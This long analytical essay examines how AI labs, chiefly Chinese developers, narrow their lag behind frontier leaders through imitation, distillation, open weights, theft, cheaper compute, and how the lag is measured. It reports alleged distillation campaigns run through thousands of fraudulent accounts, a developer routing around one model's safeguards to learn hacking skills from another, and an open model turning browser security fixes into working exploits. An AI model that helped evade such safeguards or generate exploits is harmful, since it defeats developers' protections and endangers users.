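A follower can learn some of what the leader knows by reading its papers, studying its products, hiring its staff or training on its models' answers. But the leader can learn from followers too, so imitation narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that if a technique makes everyone's compute more efficient by the same factor, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

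### News, papers, products and people

When a company sees a rival's approach succeed, it can commit its own researchers to that approach. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after Roger Bannister did. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several companies built their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. These companies learned immediately that the approach worked, but each still had to find a method because the news didn't include instructions.

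Competitors can learn methods from published papers. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and DeepSeek published its method for training R1, making it available to American companies as well as Chinese ones. Papers usually leave out the data, much of the code and most of the failed attempts, but outsiders can work out a lot of this themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information.

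Even with a complete recipe, an imitator needs time to train a model. If a training run lasts three months, a company that understands a new method on the day of its release will still be three months behind. Zhipu and MiniMax also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so other people's discoveries haven't spared them most of the research.

Competitors can learn more about a model than its maker announces, because any customer can measure how fast it answers, what it costs, which tools it uses and where it fails. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out which advances mattered and rebuild them. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. The trend is striking,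 but it is based on only three data points.

Staff know things that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going when chips break. Rivals can gain this knowledge as fast as people change jobs, although new hires can't bring their old employer's chips or most of their colleagues. Staff also move from rivals to the leader. Movement between countries probably favours the leading country. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

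### Open weights and the Google memo

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies gain its abilities as soon as they download it. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the Chinese industry attribute its steady progress to DeepSeek publishing models close to the frontier, which other companies then refine to close the rest of the gap. Western companies borrow from China as well. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* recounts that Thinking Machines, an American developer, trained its Inkling model from scratch but began refining it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

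An open model's weights don't include the training data or show how to build a better model. As long as the leader keeps its own models closed, open releases mostly bring weaker followers up to the level of the best follower.

In 2023 a Google researcher expected much more from this channel. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks volunteers were running it on laptops and refining it for a few hundred dollars. In an internal memo that leaked in May, the researcher wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors. The researcher claimed that volunteers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

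Some of that progress was an illusion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but closer testing showed that the models had learned its style without its accuracy. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely improved them, but starting from a larger model did help.

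The companies that the memo said had no moat have since grown enormously, and Google has built some of the world's best models. The memo was right that methods would spread quickly, and free models now limit what the leaders can charge. But companies with large budgets and many chips built the open models that came closest to the frontier, and the volunteers never caught up.

### What a student model gains from a teacher

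In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. They trained the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer, which shows which other answers came close as well as which one ranked first. Companies that sell access to their models don't normally reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to rely on the text the models produce. It can train the student on the teacher's answers and reasoning, or use the teacher to clean data and grade the student's work.

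A model can learn far more from another model's reasoning than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Training on questions and answers raised its score on school mathematics problems from 1 percent to 3 percent, while training on reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. Some of this gain may come from learning to set out an answer properly, since the original model got almost everything wrong. The reasoning helped much less on harder problems, where the model scored 11 percent after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning.

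The student's size matters too. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with the results below. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
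| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model reaches 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. A follower can therefore appear close to the leader on one test and far behind on another. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

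A large student may also fall short, because it trains only on questions somebody thought to ask. The best models now owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mainly from its own attempts, which a teacher can't make for it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation provides a cheap starting point but the big gains come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently.

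The most capable model isn't always the best teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert reports that teams building open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller one often works better. *TraceForge* (2026) offers one reason. Its student models learned more from reasoning in a style familiar to their own model family than from the teacher's original reasoning, by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. But a poor fit doesn't always cancel the advantage of a stronger teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends checking that distillation helps at all and, if it does, choosing the better-performing teacher when the difference is large.

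A student model may also pick up some of the teacher's private training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if the teacher reproduces that data in its answers, the teacher's owner loses part of an advantage that was expensive to build.

### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies training on a rival's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

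| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
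| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers. According to Lawfare, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a company to collect such conversations by reselling access to American models.

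OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google reported frequent attempts to copy its Gemini models but did not name those responsible (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*).

The American government also made this accusation in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse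 China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba didn't respond when a Chinese newspaper asked about Anthropic's letter. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the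 ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which comes from its own account records. The counts also include more than distillation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, which is closer to employing an AI researcher than to copying a model. On the other hand, the counts leave out any distillation that Anthropic didn't detect and any that used other companies' models.

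### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Sources disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, and Anthropic attributes Chinese advances to it "in significant part". In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, instead attributes much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

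CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that distillation matters a great deal. Chinese developers compete fiercely and have little compute to spare, so they would be unlikely to run such large distillation campaigns if these didn't help. They also have fewer domestic suppliers of expert-written training data than their American rivals. But CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the effect. A proper test would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

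Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, almost all from MiniMax and Moonshot. By comparison, the institute refined its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial, because adding another model's outputs to a training programme is difficult and sometimes makes the student model worse. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges looked negligible to Lambert, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks, which weakens that part of the argument.

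Lambert's other argument, that distilled examples account for a smaller share of the final result as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, has held up better. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. This is consistent with the claim that Moonshot used Fable, since it could have done so late in K3's development and gained little. In the ten-day sample that Anthropic describes, Moonshot sent most of its customers' requests to Opus, a less capable model.

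Epoch AI compared several distilled models with their teachers and rivals and weakly concluded that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. At the frontier's recent pace, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be a year behind. If distillation cut its compute needs to a third, the follower would be about six months behind, close to the seven-month average for Chinese models. Distillation could therefore plausibly explain a large part of the difference between a year and seven months, but so could good research, chips that don't appear in the estimates, or any of the other channels.

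ByteDance offers a rough test of whether distillation saves compute. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned distillation of rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro needed a lot of compute for its ability, as we would expect if distillation does save compute. But ByteDance is also much richer than Moonshot or Zhipu, so it had less reason to economise.

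Even if distilling American models explains much of Chinese labs' past progress, they may not need it in future. China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, although paying them costs more than querying a model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access completely would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the data of Xiaomi or ByteDance. Even a temporary setback could matter if AI is speeding up AI research. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, note that a follower that has narrowed the gap by copying is in a stronger position when that acceleration begins. They also warn that distillation can make outsiders overestimate what China could develop by itself.

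### Theft

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model, with none of the losses of distillation. Running it would still take chips, and the copy would immediately start falling behind newer models. A thief would learn more about how to build the next model from stolen designs or code, but would need skilled people to use them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. American developers have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation gets around that protection because it needs only the answers that the developer sells.

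### How AI compares with other technologies

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how that the imitator lacked. Even so, competitors had copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

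Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) found that weapons had become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. A century later, China had great difficulty matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. A modern fighter combines so many demanding parts that much of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in the experience of large organisations, and spies can't get it by copying documents.

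AI models have so far been easier to copy than the average product Mansfield studied. R1 took perhaps 10 percent as much compute to train as o1, though that figure leaves out research and failed experiments. Mansfield's imitations cost an average of 65 percent as much as developing the originals. Rivals can train on a model's answers, whereas an engineer learns little about building a fighter plane by watching one fly. AI developers also share a common design and many of the same software tools.

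The chips are much more like the fighter. China is still behind in making them, even though everyone knows what the best ones can do. Training could become more like this too, if progress depends increasingly on huge data centres and on practice environments that each company builds for itself. A follower would then learn less from papers and models' answers, and imitation would become slower and more expensive.

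### Where imitation stops

Someone who only copies can't get ahead of the original. If a follower begins copying when the leader releases a model, then

lag = time the leader holds the model back + time needed to copy it

If copying takes four months, a leader that releases each model immediately keeps a four-month lead. If it first uses the model privately for five months, it keeps a nine-month lead. A follower that also does original research can narrow the gap further, and because copying the basics took little compute, it has more left for new ideas. It may then overtake the leader, but because of its new ideas rather than the copying.

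A distilled model can also surpass the model it learned from. The White House wrote in April that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. Interconnects cites a case inside Anthropic, where a version of Claude Sonnet that had learned from the larger Opus became the company's flagship. Surpassing the original requires good further training after distillation, so the developer of the distilled model needs its own compute.

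Leaders can make imitation harder by publishing and releasing less. American developers already hide much of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't open to the public. Yet in September Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had tried to learn these skills from Fable, given up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model. One leader's caution therefore gives limited protection while a competitor sells a model that is almost as good. Once a Chinese developer has trained a model in a skill and published the weights, other Chinese developers can learn the skill from that model without using an American one.

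Holding models back is also expensive, because the leader gives up some of the revenue that would pay for its next model. Interconnects expects no leading developer to stop selling programmers access to its models any time soon.

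## Erosion through falling costs

Even a leader that blocked all imitation couldn't keep a given level of capability to itself for long, because the cost of reaching that level falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because both chips and training methods improved.

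### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Some buyers get much more performance per dollar than average. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its chips at cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export controls, gave about a seventh as much as the GB300. These figures measure peak arithmetic and ignore memory, so they probably understate how useful the H20 is for running models. Still, a follower that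 can't buy the best chips benefits less from falling costs than the leader does.

### Better software

Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same capability. A rate of 3× a year means a third of the compute is enough after one year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, compares estimates from two papers Ho co-wrote, a paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and an essay by Aaron Scher, and adds Ho's own best guess. Scher's estimate and Ho's guess have 80 percent ranges, and the others have 95 percent ranges.

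| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because developers seldom reveal how much compute they used, and because a few unusual models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Statistical models avoid such extreme results but are based on the assumption that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

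MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, measures something slightly different, the fall in the minimum compute needed to reach a level that others have already reached. The 60× figure comes from one way of averaging the data, and Scher's overall guess is 20×. This kind of progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer catching up can train on the leader's outputs. It can also move costs from training to use. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version points out that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost, because reasoning models do so much of their work after training.

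### Cheaper running

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, partly because of competition and better chips. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the paper looks only at open models and removes the fall in hardware prices, which gives an estimate of about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a 2024 estimate of 3× for training and Amodei's guess of about 4×. A rate for running models can't confirm a rate for training them, even though the figures are close.

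Chips are also getting better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

### Does software progress depend on scale?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. Yet Ho notes that the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. One possible explanation is that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

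*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The tested improvements raised the efficiency of small models by a factor of less than 10, or less than 100 when combined with other improvements from published research.

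Most of the missing progress seems to come from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the early transformer alone would account for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data would add another 3.7-fold gain. The total gain would be about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year.

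The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The researchers also couldn't search thoroughly for the best LSTM settings, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the difference. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that the improvements that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

The other explanation is better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues for it, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests it by combining publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods 3.7 times. The combined rate was only 1.57× a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× a year with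 data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han used less than a millionth of GPT-4's training compute, so they may have missed gains that appear only at larger scale.

These two explanations have different consequences for a follower. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply that ten times as much compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2, so the leader gains most from this kind of improvement. If the improvement looks unpromising in small tests, the leader may also be the only one able to discover it. By contrast, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, because large ones have room to learn from almost everything. Public datasets are also free, though a follower still has to pay for expert-written examples and practice environments, or get them by distillation.

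Scale dependence would also weaken a research loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely for this reason, but doesn't rule it out.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of capability because it costs less. The performance effect is that developers, including the leader, get more capability for the same money.

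Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. Their budgets stay the same, but each dollar becomes three times as effective every year.

| Years from now | Cost of the leader's present model | Leader's budget, in today's terms | Follower's budget, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $300 million |
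| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The follower can afford the leader's present model soon after the second year, but by then the leader is training models that would cost over $9 billion today. Falling costs help both, because a given level of capability takes less money to reach and a given budget buys more capability.

Unlike other savings, distillation gives access to existing capabilities without extending the frontier. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A leader with no better model to distill from can't use this method to get further ahead.

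The leader's advantage can shrink even if its share of compute doesn't. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Near such a ceiling, followers catch up because the leader can barely improve. Pilz and colleagues give trading as an opposite case, because a program only slightly faster than its rivals can earn most of the profit.

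The leader can also increase its spending faster than the follower. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. If a leader's compute grew 4× a year and a follower's 3×, with software improving 3× a year for both, the follower's lag would grow by about a month and a half each year.

### From compute to lag

The time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on how much less compute it has and how fast its effective compute grows:

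lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute)

The formula assumes that their methods are equally good. In the table, 3× growth represents a follower that can't get more compute but whose software improves 3× a year. At 9×, which is close to the frontier's recent tenfold growth, the follower's compute also triples every year. At 30×, its compute triples and its software improves 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess.

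| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag at 3× growth | Lag at 9× growth | Lag at 30× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 14 times | 29 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 25 months | 16 months |

A lag also corresponds to a difference in effective compute. If effective compute grows 9× a year, a six-month lag is a threefold difference, because tripling twice in a year gives ninefold growth. The average Chinese lag of seven months is a 3.6-fold difference.

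The real difference in compute appears to be larger. In the sample of AI supercomputers from March 2025, the United States had five times China's computing performance. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, a 14-fold difference. Neither figure shows how much compute went into any particular model, and Chinese developers can also use chips abroad or smuggled ones. If the true disadvantage is between five- and 14-fold, Chinese developers should be nine to 14 months behind at 9× growth. Imitation, or better research than their rivals', would then have to explain two to seven months of catching up, which is equivalent to cutting their compute needs by a factor of 1.4 to 4.

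That conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate. At 30×, a fivefold disadvantage would mean a lag of under six months, leaving nothing for imitation to explain. At 3×, imitation would have to reduce the compute needed by a factor of between 2.6 and 7. The calculation could also count imitation twice, because estimates of catch-up progress such as Scher's already include some of the gains from distillation.

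The formula also builds in some imitation by assuming that new methods reach the follower immediately. If they arrive six months late and software improves 3× a year, the follower needs 1.7 times as much compute to compensate. At 9× annual growth, that adds three months to its lag.

The dispute about scale matters most for a follower that can't get more chips. If a follower's compute grows about fourfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage leaves it 11 months behind when software progress is 3× a year, and 15 months behind when it is 1.6×. If its compute doesn't grow, slowing software progress from 3× to 1.6× increases the lag from two years to almost five.

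### Frontier performance at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched frontier models from six to 12 months earlier. The lag was longest on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use might be longer.

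Small models kept improving in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B, which can run on a laptop with compressed weights, matched the eight-month-old GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The small model did better on agentic tasks but far worse on a test of factual knowledge, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10, because it has less room to store facts and more reasoning doesn't make up for the missing ones.

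By August, a successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on Artificial Analysis's index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Artificial Analysis has since introduced a harder version of the index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 instead of 52. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so it is difficult to say whether Epoch AI's range of six to 12 months still holds.

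Better hardware explains little of this progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most that laptop offered from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the top score rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

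A model that fits on a small computer can still be expensive to develop or use. Epoch AI found in 2025 that developers of recent open models were training them on about 20 times as much data per parameter as would make the best use of training compute. This makes training more expensive but gives users a smaller model. Home users therefore depend on a company that is willing to pay for the training and publish the weights. Small models may also need many more tokens to do a job. Qwen3.8 27B takes about 29 minutes per task, nearly twice the median for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis.

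### One copy or a million

Having a model as good as last year's frontier doesn't provide the compute to run it at the leader's scale. Qwen3.8 27B produces about 64 tokens a second on a typical commercial service, or 5.5 million a day. By Chan and colleagues' measure of 500,000 tokens per working day, that equals 11 researchers, if the model were good enough to do their work. Matching the 10 trillion tokens a day that they estimate for OpenAI would take 1.8 million copies running at that speed. Giving each copy its own $2,500 card would cost $4.5 billion before electricity. One card can serve several requests at once, so the real cost might be much lower, but it would still be far more than a hobbyist or a university could afford.

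The leader would keep this advantage even if AI models reached a ceiling and everyone had equally good ones. A follower with a tenth of the compute could run only a tenth as many copies, which matters for work that can use millions of them, such as research or running a large part of an economy.

Some harmful uses need far less compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models, and their ability to run more copies, to find such weaknesses first. They doubt this would work in every field. In biology, for example, even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped design.

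## How the lag is measured, and why estimates differ

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some followers are further behind than others, but much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use, what they count as catching up, and which day they measure.

### From many tests to one score

A benchmark is a set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. Older models solve almost none of the tasks in a new benchmark, and testers seldom run every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, includes 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

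Testers combine such patchy results with item response theory, a method from the study of exams. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With models as the students, the simplest version is

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, two units raise it to 88 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent.

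Suppose model A solves 73 percent of an easy benchmark whose tasks have difficulty 0, and model B solves 88 percent. A's ability is then 1 and B's is 2. If B solves 27 percent of a hard benchmark, the tasks in that benchmark have difficulty 3. A model C that solves half of them therefore has ability 3, which puts it 2 units ahead of A, although A and C were never run on the same benchmark.

The ECI works in nearly the same way, but it uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Its unit is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag*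 (2026) explains.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks (measured by how long they take humans) that a model completes about half the time. By that conversion, a model 8 points ahead can do tasks about three times as long.

A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. For some older benchmarks, Epoch AI also relies on scores that AI developers reported for their own models. Still, *Messier* (2026), which applied the simple formula to a separate collection of test results, ranked 74 models in much the same order as the ECI (a correlation of 0.84). This supports the broad ranking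 more than it supports the order of two recent models a few points apart.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. The lag for the day is the time since that date.

To test whether the gap between two models is significant, Epoch AI repeatedly drew a random sample from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule gives an average lag of four months. The average would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher.

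Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, is an example. In Epoch AI's September data it scored 151.0, just above GPT-5 Pro (150.3) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), which Google released on 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lenient rule treats K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as level because the ranges around their scores overlap. The lag is then counted from 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), and comes to just over four months. The lenient rule therefore shortens the follower's measured lag, and shortens it more when the scores are less certain.

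The average gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, doesn't depend on either rule. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 8 points is 6.4 months of progress, with an interval of 5.6 to 8.8 months. A newer estimate of 14 points a year gives 6.9 months. Both results are much closer to the strict lag of six months than to the headline figure of four.

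Epoch AI says even its own estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release all of their best models.

### Eight months or two

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro within a week of its release in April 2026. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older.

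CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight.

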